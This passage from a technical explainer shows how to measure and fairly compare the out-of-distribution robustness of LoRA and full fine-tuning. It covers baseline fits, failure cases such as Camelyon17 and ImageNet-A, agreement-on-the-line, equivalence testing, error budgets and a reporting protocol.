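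CLIP's accuracy on sketches is the same under either baseline, but the two-test-set result changes the explanation for it. The models are about as accurate on sketches as one would expect from their accuracy on ImageNet and LAION images together.

### What a single test set can miss about PEFT

The same team fine-tuned its CLIP models on ImageNet, both in the ordinary way and with WiSE-FT, which averaged the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally. They left these models out of the baseline fit. The table gives the average ρ over the four shifts, in percentage points:

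| Pretraining data | Method | ρ, ImageNet only | ρ, both test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| YFCC | WiSE-FT | 3.30 | 1.63 |
| LAION | Ordinary fine-tuning | −1.29 | 2.01 |
| LAION | WiSE-FT | 8.29 | 4.68 |

For the LAION models, WiSE-FT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is 9.6 points with one ID test set and 2.7 points with two. For the YFCC models, the lead falls from 4.3 points to 1.9. These figures are averages, and the results vary a lot between shifted datasets. With both ID test sets, the WiSE-FT models from LAION had a ρ of 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch but only 0.3 on ObjectNet.

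WiSE-FT's lead probably shrinks because the method averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. The resulting model should keep more of the pretrained model's accuracy on LAION images, so the two-test-set baseline predicts higher OOD accuracy for it.

PEFT could have a similar effect. A model that moves less from its pretrained weights may keep more accuracy on the pretraining distribution, and a baseline that uses only the fine-tuning distribution can't account for this. Shi and colleagues did not test PEFT, so this is an inference.

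Here is an invented example with w_x = 0.6, w_y = 0.4 and b = −0.5, where x is accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution and y is accuracy on the pretraining distribution:

| Run | x | y | OOD accuracy | Prediction from x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80% | 50% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| LoRA | 80% | 65% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

Any baseline that uses x alone makes the same prediction for both runs, so LoRA's ρ is 5.9 points higher. A baseline that uses both test sets gives each run a ρ of zero.

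LoRA would still be the better choice in this example, since it is more accurate on the shifted data and equally accurate on the fine-tuning task. But its advantage would come from keeping more general ability, not from any special resistance to the shift. This can happen even when both methods start from the same checkpoint, because they can differ in how much of that ability they preserve.

Keeping accuracy on the pretraining distribution also doesn't guarantee better OOD accuracy, as the replay-buffer experiment showed. Testing both fine-tuned models on held-out pretraining data shows how much of that accuracy each one kept.

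That isn't always possible, and Shi and colleagues list several limits of their method:

- It requires knowing what every model trained on, which rules out models with private training data.
- It is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model with averaged weights, so they draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT.
- It assumes that the two ID distributions are closer to each other than to the shifted data.
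- Large pretraining collections may contain images much like the "OOD" test images, which makes the shift smaller for some models than for others.

The two-test-set measure can rank models differently from the single-test-set measure even when all the models were trained on the same data. Among the LAION models, its ranking on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.49 with the ranking from a single LAION test set. In such cases, Shi and colleagues recommend using it to supplement the single-test-set measure, not replace it.

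### Shifts with no line

On some shifts, ID accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD accuracy even for ordinary models. The best-known case is Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS. The task is to detect tumors in small patches of tissue. The shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph slides differently.

Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Large differences remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

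One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set may contain few independent examples. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing the images with many altered copies of a few originals. OOD accuracy varied much more when they replaced the test images than when they replaced the training images.

One can always fit a line to such data and subtract its predictions, but the resulting ρ will mostly reflect the scatter. A 20-point lead for one LoRA run over one full fine-tuning run on Camelyon17 would be very weak evidence that LoRA is more robust. A useful comparison would need many runs of each method and should report the whole range of OOD accuracies.

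Gaussian noise is a simpler case. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the probit line had an R² of only 0.44. An extension of their Gaussian model suggests why. Suppose the source data vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the variance along its weights is

v = θᵀΣθ / ‖θ‖².

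Noise with variance s² in every direction raises this to v + s², and the mean stays the same. Therefore

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) / √(1 + s²/v).

The slope now depends on v, which differs between classifiers. If the noise has s² = 1, two classifiers with 95% ID accuracy have OOD accuracies of 93% and 77% when v is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The noise lowers OOD accuracy more for the classifier that relies on directions in which the source data vary little.

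If the shift instead multiplies all of Σ by a constant, every classifier has the same slope and the classifiers fall on a line again. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93.

Ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights, also improves effective robustness in the theoretical setting with uneven variance. So two fine-tuning methods with different penalties could respond differently to noise for reasons unrelated to the number of weights they train.

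For corrupted images, it makes sense to check the fit for each corruption separately, because an average mixes corruptions that have a good baseline, such as fog, with others that don't. The problem seems milder for larger images, since Miller and colleagues saw a more linear trend for every corruption on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### A line with a bend

The creators of ImageNet-A used a ResNet-50 to filter its images. As a result, the baseline is nearly flat up to the ResNet-50's ID accuracy and steep above it. Shi and colleagues left the dataset out of their study because of the filtering and its effect on the baseline.

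A single line fitted through both the flat and steep parts of the trend predicts too high an accuracy near the bend. Suppose ordinary models with ID accuracies of 70%, 76% and 81% score 2%, 2% and 42% on the shifted data. These numbers are invented, but the steep part rises by eight points per point of ID accuracy, as on ImageNet-A. A logit line through the two outer models predicts 11% for the middle one, so that model gets a ρ of −9 points even though it is ordinary.

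This matters if LoRA and full fine-tuning end at different distances from the bend. Taori and colleagues fit a separate line on each side, which works if there are enough baseline models on both. Another option is to fit a flexible curve, as Boglioni and colleagues did for language models, but estimating it takes even more baseline models.

The choice of images may also create a bias that no baseline curve can correct. ImageNet-A excludes images that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, which should hurt models that make similar mistakes more than models that make different ones. CLIP seems to make different mistakes, so a fine-tuning method that leaves CLIP more intact could gain on ImageNet-A partly because of this filtering. Nobody seems to have tested this for PEFT, but the possibility is a reason to report ImageNet-A separately instead of averaging it with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

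### A line that slopes the wrong way

Under the sign rule, a method with lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than another has the higher ρ. This assumes that the baseline OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. If the true relationship is negative, underfitting alone would produce the same pattern.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. The usual cause is a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in the source data but misleads on the shifted data. In the waterbirds dataset, for example, each photo background is paired with one type of bird in training and the other type in testing, so relying more on the background raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy.

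On Camelyon17, researchers took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained just the final layer of each network for one to ten epochs with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all the networks, longer training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

These ID accuracies covered a narrow range, so the trend was sometimes hard to see. It was much clearer among about 24,000 further models, which the team trained in groups of 24 with a penalty for relying on the same features. Some of these models had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than any from ordinary training. The evidence that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises is therefore strongest for models that people wouldn't train in normal fine-tuning.

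Teney and colleagues also showed that a study can easily miss the pattern. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Many studies similarly keep only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy from each run, which discards the checkpoints that could reveal a trade-off.

The results most relevant to fine-tuning methods come from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models label as toxic or not. The OOD score is accuracy on the worst-scoring group, where each group combines a label with a topic such as religion or gender. With linear probes on a small frozen language model, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy was also close to the best OOD. With full fine-tuning, the two scores usually peaked at different epochs, and each then declined.

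This is some evidence that freezing weights avoids a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the probe had higher OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. If ID accuracy rises and then falls during full fine-tuning, one run can pass through the same ID accuracy twice with different OOD accuracies. A comparison with LoRA should then use the higher OOD accuracy, since early stopping could have reached it.

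Sanyal and colleagues identify label noise (wrong labels in the training data) as another factor that contributes to a reversed line. Features that are useful for the task can't help a model memorize a wrong label, so it has to rely on irrelevant ones, called nuisance features. Relying on them does little harm on the source data but can cause errors when the shift changes them.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. For an input that it correctly gives a positive score, the shift causes a mistake with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

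Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

The weights on the nuisance features have sizes between τ and M, and γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against them. The spread of the shift is σ, and C is the largest positive score the classifier gives to any source input. The theorem applies only if C is at most kτγ, so the nuisance features together must be able to outweigh that score. When this condition holds, Γ grows as the classifier uses more nuisance features or puts more weight on all of them.

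More training data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. This happened in a simulation with one useful feature among 300 and 20% label noise, because larger training sets contained more wrong labels to memorize.

The researchers then fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet models on satellite images from FMoW. They made the type of object in each image correlate with its region and corrupted each training label with 50% probability. Among models that fitted every training label, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the models did not fit them all, for example because of early stopping or stronger regularization.

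A PEFT method with few trained parameters might memorize fewer wrong labels than full fine-tuning, though Sanyal and colleagues did not test this. It could then have lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy, which would count as a robustness advantage under the sign rule. But in their experiments, fitting the training data less completely had a similar effect without PEFT. The right control is full fine-tuning stopped before it memorizes the noise, with OOD accuracy measured at every checkpoint. Training accuracy is a useful warning sign because a model that fits 100% of labels known to be noisy must have memorized some mistakes.

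### Too little spread in ID accuracy

A baseline can also fail because all the models do almost equally well on the source data. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 frozen image networks on photographs of white blood cells. They trained a linear probe on each network's features to recognize five cell types in images from one laboratory dataset, then tested the probe on three datasets from other scanners and sites.

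The ID macro-F1 scores all lay between 0.980 and 0.997. On MLL23, the dataset with the largest shift, scores ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. Sharma and Tapadiva found that effective robustness mostly reproduced the ranking by OOD score and concluded that it was uninformative.

The standard error of a fitted slope shows why. With uᵢ as the transformed ID scores, ū as their mean and s as the typical scatter around the line, it is

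SE(w) = s / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)²).

If the ID scores barely differ, the denominator is small and the slope could be almost anything.

A logit scale spreads such scores out, since 0.980 becomes 3.9 and 0.997 becomes 5.8, but it also magnifies noise. The ID test set contained about 3,090 images. If the scores were simple accuracies, the worst network would have made about 62 mistakes and the best about 9. Six more mistakes would then move the best network more than a quarter of the way toward the worst on the logit scale.

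Comparing models with equal ID scores doesn't require a baseline. Two networks pretrained on tissue slides, Lunit-DINO and Phikon, both scored 0.995 on the source data, but on MLL23 they scored 0.609 and 0.410. Any baseline would predict nearly the same MLL23 score for both, so Lunit-DINO's ρ is about 20 points higher.

When scores are this high, however, ID accuracies have to match exactly to count as equal. The local slope of a logit baseline has x(1 − x) in its denominator, where x is ID accuracy, so the slope becomes very steep as x approaches 1. With w = 0.8 and a predicted OOD accuracy of 60%, the slope is 1.2 at 80% ID accuracy but about 39 at 99.5%. Two scores that both round to 0.995 can differ by a tenth of a point, which at that slope changes the predicted OOD accuracy by almost four points. This is far too little to explain Lunit-DINO's lead, but it could explain a three-point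 difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Adding weaker models to the baseline would widen the range, but a few would not be enough. Sharma and Tapadiva also trained a small ResNet-18 from scratch, which had an ID score of 0.908. It did better than ten of the fifteen frozen networks on one of the shifted datasets and worse than all of them on the other two. A line that depended on this one model would have a very different slope for each dataset. A harder ID test set would also work, as long as it came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data or the baseline models were also tested on it.

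The study also includes DinoBloom, a family of networks for blood-cell images that had been pretrained on all three shifted datasets, so these test data were not new to it. When Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a different network on images from one of these datasets, its score on that dataset rose by 0.28, compared with 0.15 on MLL23. DinoBloom's results showed no clear sign of such a benefit, but they can't rule one out.

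### Checking for a line without OOD labels

Finding out whether a shift has a usable line normally requires labeled OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a check that uses the agreement between two models instead. Agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer, right or wrong, so it can be measured on unlabeled data.

The check works as follows:

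1. Run a set of neural networks on unlabeled ID and OOD data.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the agreement on each dataset.
3. Apply the probit transformation and fit a line that predicts OOD agreement from ID agreement.

Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy followed a tight line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and offset. When accuracy had no tight line, neither did agreement. These are some of their fits:

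| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

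Researchers could have told from the low R² for agreement on Camelyon17 that they shouldn't use a baseline there, without labeling any images from the new hospital.

The agreement line doesn't exactly match the accuracy line, even when both are tight. For a CIFAR-10 model with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line predicts 83.6% on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line predicts 87.6%. Using the agreement line as the baseline would make such a model's ρ four points too low. At 85% ID accuracy the error is about 4.5 points, so most of it would cancel when comparing two methods.

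Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, and mainly studied networks trained for a long time. Fine-tuned models are a harder case, because runs that start from the same pretrained weights may make the same mistakes. Saxena, Kim and colleagues tested this with CLIP and several language models in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). They varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting values of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used.

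Only random final layers reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other sources of randomness, the models agreed almost as often on shifted data as on source data, so the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal. The table shows the average error when the researchers used agreement to predict OOD performance, as a percentage of the true value:

| Models and shift | Random final layers | Random data order | Random data subsets |
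|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP linear probes, CIFAR-10 to corrupted CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Fully fine-tuned language models, SQuAD to Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Fully fine-tuned language models, MNLI to SNLI | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Random final layers don't always make the predictions accurate. For fully fine-tuned CLIP models on corrupted CIFAR-10, the average error was still 29%.

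This limits the check for PEFT studies. Mai and colleagues, for instance, started their CLIP runs from a final layer built from the class names, so the runs would lack the randomness the check seems to need. An agreement line close to the diagonal would then predict almost no accuracy loss under the shift, and every model would appear to have a negative ρ.

Saxena and colleagues report that random final layers also had this effect with several PEFT methods. But they treat LoRA as a form of full fine-tuning and use it for models too large to train in full, so their results don't show whether LoRA and full fine-tuning of the same model share an accuracy line.

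Agreement may still help when ID accuracy can't separate the models. In the blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva ranked the networks by how often their predictions matched the others'. This ranking correlated at 0.88 with the true ranking on MLL23, compared with 0.27 for ID score. They tested this only with equal numbers of each cell type, and another label-free measure that did well under those conditions failed when the proportions were realistic.

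Agreement can't replace OOD labels in the comparison itself. The simplest way to predict a model's OOD accuracy from agreement is to assume the model lies on the line, which sets its ρ to zero by definition. A researcher can use agreement to choose suitable shifts, but still needs labeled OOD data to find out whether LoRA is above the line.

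## How to run and report a fair comparison

A fair comparison of PEFT and full fine-tuning uses the same starting point and tuning effort for both, and measures the difference in OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy. It also needs enough runs and test examples to separate a real difference from noise.

### The protocol

1. Before training anything, choose the OOD test sets, the number of random seeds and the smallest difference that would matter. Otherwise it is easy to settle later on whichever test set or margin favors one method. Alderete and colleagues recorded a hash of each analysis plan, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.
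2. Start every run from one pretrained checkpoint, one training set and the same final layer, because all three can affect ρ. Remove test examples that also occur in the training data. In the prompt-safety dataset that Alderete and colleagues used, 219 of the 1,964 test prompts were also in the training set, 34 of them with a different label.
3. Tune the learning rate separately for each method, with the same number of rates and seeds. The range should be wide enough that accuracy falls at both ends, since a best rate at the edge of the range may not be the best one available.
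4. Choose settings and final models on ID validation data only, and keep that data separate from the ID test set. Choosing by OOD accuracy uses information that wouldn't be available in practice. Choosing by any test score also inflates it. In an early search on their test set, Alderete and colleagues found rates that improved LoRA by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but picking the best of five rates could have produced a gain of 1.0 by chance.
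5. Save checkpoints throughout training, more often near the start, because ρ can peak early. Save the predictions on each test example as well. Ponnock kept checkpoints every five epochs but image-level results only for finished models, so the comparisons at matched accuracy have no bootstrap intervals.
6. Trace a full fine-tuning curve and a PEFT curve by testing all the checkpoints on the ID test set and every OOD set. Add some shorter completed runs, because a checkpoint partway through a long schedule can differ from a completed run at the same ID accuracy. The full fine-tuning runs should include LP-FT, which trains the final layer first, and weight averaging with the zero-shot model if there is one. Otherwise PEFT may only be beating a weak version of full fine-tuning.
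7. Compare the curves at several ID accuracies where they overlap, interpolating between checkpoints on logit or probit axes. Taking the nearest checkpoint is less accurate. In one of Ponnock's pairs, a checkpoint was 0.54 points below the target ID accuracy, which changed the gap by roughly 0.6 points.
8. If the curves don't overlap, say so. Each method still has a ρ, but there is no matched difference to report, and extending a curve past its last checkpoint would mean guessing the result.

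Researchers skip step 3 most often. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants, 46 of which reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants themselves, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another. In one set of runs, the best learning rates for two of the methods differed by a factor of ten.

In theory, the best learning rate should differ between fine-tuning methods. It is roughly inversely proportional to the steepest curvature of the training loss, which depends on which parameters a method trains and how it initializes them. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA typically needs a rate 10 to 100 times that of full fine-tuning. That range is too wide for a rule of thumb to replace a search over learning rates.

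### A comparison that tuning changed

The October 2026 study by Alderete and colleagues shows how much a search can change the result. They trained a 400-million-parameter encoder on about 29,000 prompts, with 15 seeds per method. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe prompts. They decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within ±2 points.

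| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from earlier work | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Selected by the same search | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

(The differences use unrounded scores.)

The search covered six rates per method, from one eighth to five times the original rate, with five seeds at each. The best rate for both methods was a quarter of the original. At the original rate, full fine-tuning had scored only 0.2 points below its best on the validation data, but LoRA had scored 3.4 points below its best. The first comparison therefore mostly measured a poor choice of rate for LoRA. Tuning also reduced the standard deviation of LoRA's score across seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65.

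This is good evidence that the two methods can fit the source data equally well on this task, but we can infer little from it about their robustness. The team ran OOD tests only on the models with the original rates and kept no trained weights, so testing the tuned pair would require retraining it.

In the original pair, full fine-tuning scored 69.6% and LoRA 63.8% on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes adversarial ones. LoRA was 2.1 points behind on the source data and 5.8 points behind here, so it has the higher ρ only if the baseline's average slope is above 2.8. LoRA's poorly chosen learning rate could have caused the OOD deficit too, so this apparent weakness may not come from the method itself.

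### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that the methods do not differ. If the result is not significant, the data do not provide strong evidence against that assumption. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that this can happen either because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

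Suppose LoRA leads by 1 point on an OOD test set, with three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +4.5 points. The difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a 4-point advantage for LoRA.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some margin Δ. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the researcher calculates

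(d + Δ)/SE and (Δ − d)/SE.

The first value tests whether the true difference is above −Δ, and the second tests whether it is below +Δ. The methods count as equivalent if both values exceed the critical value, which is about 1.64 for large samples and a 5% error rate. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. In the tuned comparison above, SE was about 0.22 points and the two values were about 7 and 11. In the first comparison, the second value was negative because the observed difference was slightly larger than the margin.

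Equivalence here means that the difference falls within a margin considered too small to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. In a large enough study, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin.

The verdict depends heavily on the margin Δ. The first LoRA comparison would have counted as "not equivalent" with a margin of ±1 point and as "equivalent" with ±3 points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest. In medicine, for example, patients with lower back pain report feeling slightly better, rather than the same, after an improvement of about 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale.

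Alderete and colleagues chose a margin of ±2 points because that was about two standard errors for a single run on their test set. This is less satisfactory, since a noisier test set would justify a wider margin. In a PEFT study, it would make more sense to base the margin on how much OOD accuracy users would give up for LoRA's storage savings.

### Working out the uncertainty

If a model gets a share p of n independent test images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

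SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 10,000 OOD images and 75% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25/10,000), or about 0.43 points. For two models tested on separate sets of images, the squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.43² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.61 points. The difference would have to be at least about 1.2 points to be significant at the 5% level.

The error in ρ is larger because ρ also depends on ID accuracy and on the fitted line. An error of e points in ID accuracy changes the predicted OOD accuracy by about β′ · e, where β′ is the local slope of the baseline. Combining the main sources gives

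SE(ρ)² ≈ SE(OOD)² + (β′ · SE(ID))² + SE(line)² + s²/k.

Here s is the standard deviation of ρ across seeds and k is the number of seeds.

Suppose ID accuracy is 85% on 10,000 images, so its standard error is 0.36 points. If the baseline's slope is 1.35 at that accuracy, this adds 0.48 points of error to ρ, which is more than the OOD images contribute. A large OOD test set therefore does not help much if the ID test set is small.

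Taori and colleagues estimated the error in their fitted line by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of baseline models from the original set with replacement, refitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the refitted lines' predictions at a given ID accuracy gives SE(line). This estimate will be too small if many of the baseline models are near-copies of one another.

SE(line) also doesn't measure how far individual models normally lie from the line. With dozens of baseline models, the line can be estimated very precisely even when ordinary models lie up to a point away from it. That scatter is worth publishing because whether a ρ of one point is unusual depends on it.

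Runs that differ only in their seed often vary more on OOD data than on ID data. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), three runs of a ResNet-50 on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, had a standard deviation of 0.19 points ID and 1.32 points OOD. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) cites the same pattern in BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MNLI.

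An average over several runs may not describe any of them. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models with five seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. In the two settings that generalized best, most seeds did well on all three OOD test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three.

Researchers can estimate in advance how many seeds they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, it must be at least

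2.8 · s · √(2/k).

With 15 seeds and LoRA's standard deviation of 0.65 points in the tuned comparison, the formula gives about 0.7 points. On WildJailbreak, where the standard deviation was about 3 points for both methods, it gives 3.1 points. Fifteen seeds were plenty for comparing ID accuracy but too few to detect a small difference in OOD accuracy.

### Testing both methods on the same images

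Testing both models on the same images removes much of the noise, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each example and using the variation in those differences:

SE(A − B) = √(Var(score of A − score of B)/n).

For right-or-wrong answers, let a be the share of images that only model A gets right and b the share that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is a − b, and the formula becomes

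SE(A − B) = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

Let a be the share of images that only model A gets right, and b the share that only model B gets right. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to a + b. Suppose A scores 76% and B 75% on the same 10,000 images, with a = 5.5% and b = 4.5%. The paired standard error is 0.32 points, so the one-point difference is about three standard errors. If each model were tested on a different set of 10,000 images, the same difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

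Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many pairs of language models that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the 75% example, that would be 0.43 points, instead of 0.61 for an unpaired comparison. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint may agree more often than the pairs Wang compared, which would make the error even smaller.

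Both formulas assume the test examples are independent, but SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and tissue datasets have many patches from each slide. On DROP, another reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large. For more than two methods, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single statistical model that can also allow for groups.

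This rough error budget, in percentage points, assumes five seeds per method with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and 85% ID accuracy for both methods. It also assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the OOD images and 6% of the ID images. The error of 0.20 for the line is invented.

| Source of error | ρ of one method | Difference in ρ, separate images | Difference in ρ, same images |
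|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| ID images × slope of 1.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Fitted line | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeds | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Total | 0.89 | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The error in the line cancels because both methods have the same ID accuracy. When both methods are tested on the same images, most of the remaining error comes from variation between seeds, so training more runs would reduce it more than collecting more images. With 15 seeds per method, the total error in the last column would fall to about 0.66 points.

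A bootstrap can combine all these sources without the approximations:

1. Draw the test images with replacement, using the same draw for every model. Draw whole groups if the images come in groups.
2. Draw the seeds of each method with replacement.
3. Draw the baseline models with replacement and refit the line.
4. Recalculate ρ for both methods, their difference, and the difference at matched ID accuracy.

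After several thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the differences is the interval for an equivalence test. With only three or four seeds, this interval will probably be too narrow, because so few runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs.

### What to publish

A report should contain enough for readers to check the comparison or repeat it with a different baseline:

- the ID and OOD accuracy of every run, including failed ones, and the number of test examples
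- the learning rates tried for each method, with the validation score at each one
- ρ for each method, with the baseline models named and the R² of their fit
- τ of the final PEFT model relative to the final fully fine-tuned model
- the difference in OOD accuracy at matched ID accuracy, with its interval and the margin chosen in advance
- separate results for each OOD test set, since methods can rank differently on different sets
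- a scatter plot on logit or probit axes, showing the baseline models, the line and both fine-tuning curves
- each model's predictions on each test example, which others need for paired tests

The plot is worth including even when the tables are complete, because it clearly shows features that are easy to miss in a table, such as a bend in the baseline, a cluster of failed seeds or a pair of curves that barely overlap.

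### An invented example

Suppose a team fine-tunes an image model using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with ten seeds for each method. The baseline is a set of models trained from scratch on the same data, and the team set a margin of ±1.5 points in advance. LoRA ends at 85% ID accuracy. Full fine-tuning reaches 85% partway through training and ends at 87%.

| OOD test set | Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ρ (points) |
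|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (baseline R² = 0.99) | Full fine-tuning, final | 87.0% | 78.0% | +1.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning, matched | 85.0% | 76.6% | +2.3 |
| | LoRA, final | 85.0% | 77.0% | +2.7 |
| Sketches (baseline R² = 0.93) | Full fine-tuning, final | 87.0% | 60.0% | +2.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning, matched | 85.0% | 58.7% | +4.0 |
| | LoRA, final | 85.0% | 63.7% | +9.0 |

These are the comparisons between the two methods, in percentage points:

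| OOD test set | τ of LoRA | LoRA minus full fine-tuning at 85% ID accuracy | 90% interval | Verdict at ±1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 to +1.2 | Equivalent |
| Sketches | +3.7 | +5.0 | +3.6 to +6.4 | LoRA is higher |

The team could write the following conclusion:

*At 85% ID accuracy, LoRA and full fine-tuning were equivalent on new photographs, to within 1.5 points. LoRA's final ρ was 1.7 points higher there, but 1.3 of those points arose because full fine-tuning lost effective robustness as it went on to 87%. On sketches, LoRA was 5.0 points more accurate than full fine-tuning at the same ID accuracy, so stopping full fine-tuning early would not have closed the gap.*

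The results do not support the broader claim that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning. They cover one checkpoint, one training set and two shifts, and LoRA never reached 87%, so its advantage on sketches is untested at that level. The advantage could also come from keeping more accuracy on the pretraining data, which the team could check with a second ID test set.

### Choosing a model and explaining a method

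People who use a model care about how often it is right on their data, which ρ doesn't measure. A reader could reasonably object that the calculation is irrelevant if one model has higher OOD accuracy.

That objection is correct when the goal is to choose a model. Users should then compare OOD accuracy on data like their own, or equivalently τ when choosing between a PEFT model and a fully fine-tuned one. In the example, someone classifying new photographs should prefer full fine-tuning, which is a point more accurate, unless LoRA's smaller storage requirement matters more to them. Someone classifying sketches should prefer LoRA.

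The difference in OOD accuracy at matched ID accuracy is the useful number for explaining a method, and ρ shows how both methods compare with ordinary models. If LoRA is ahead wherever the two curves overlap, someone trying to improve a model has reason to find out what LoRA preserves and try to keep it at higher ID accuracy.
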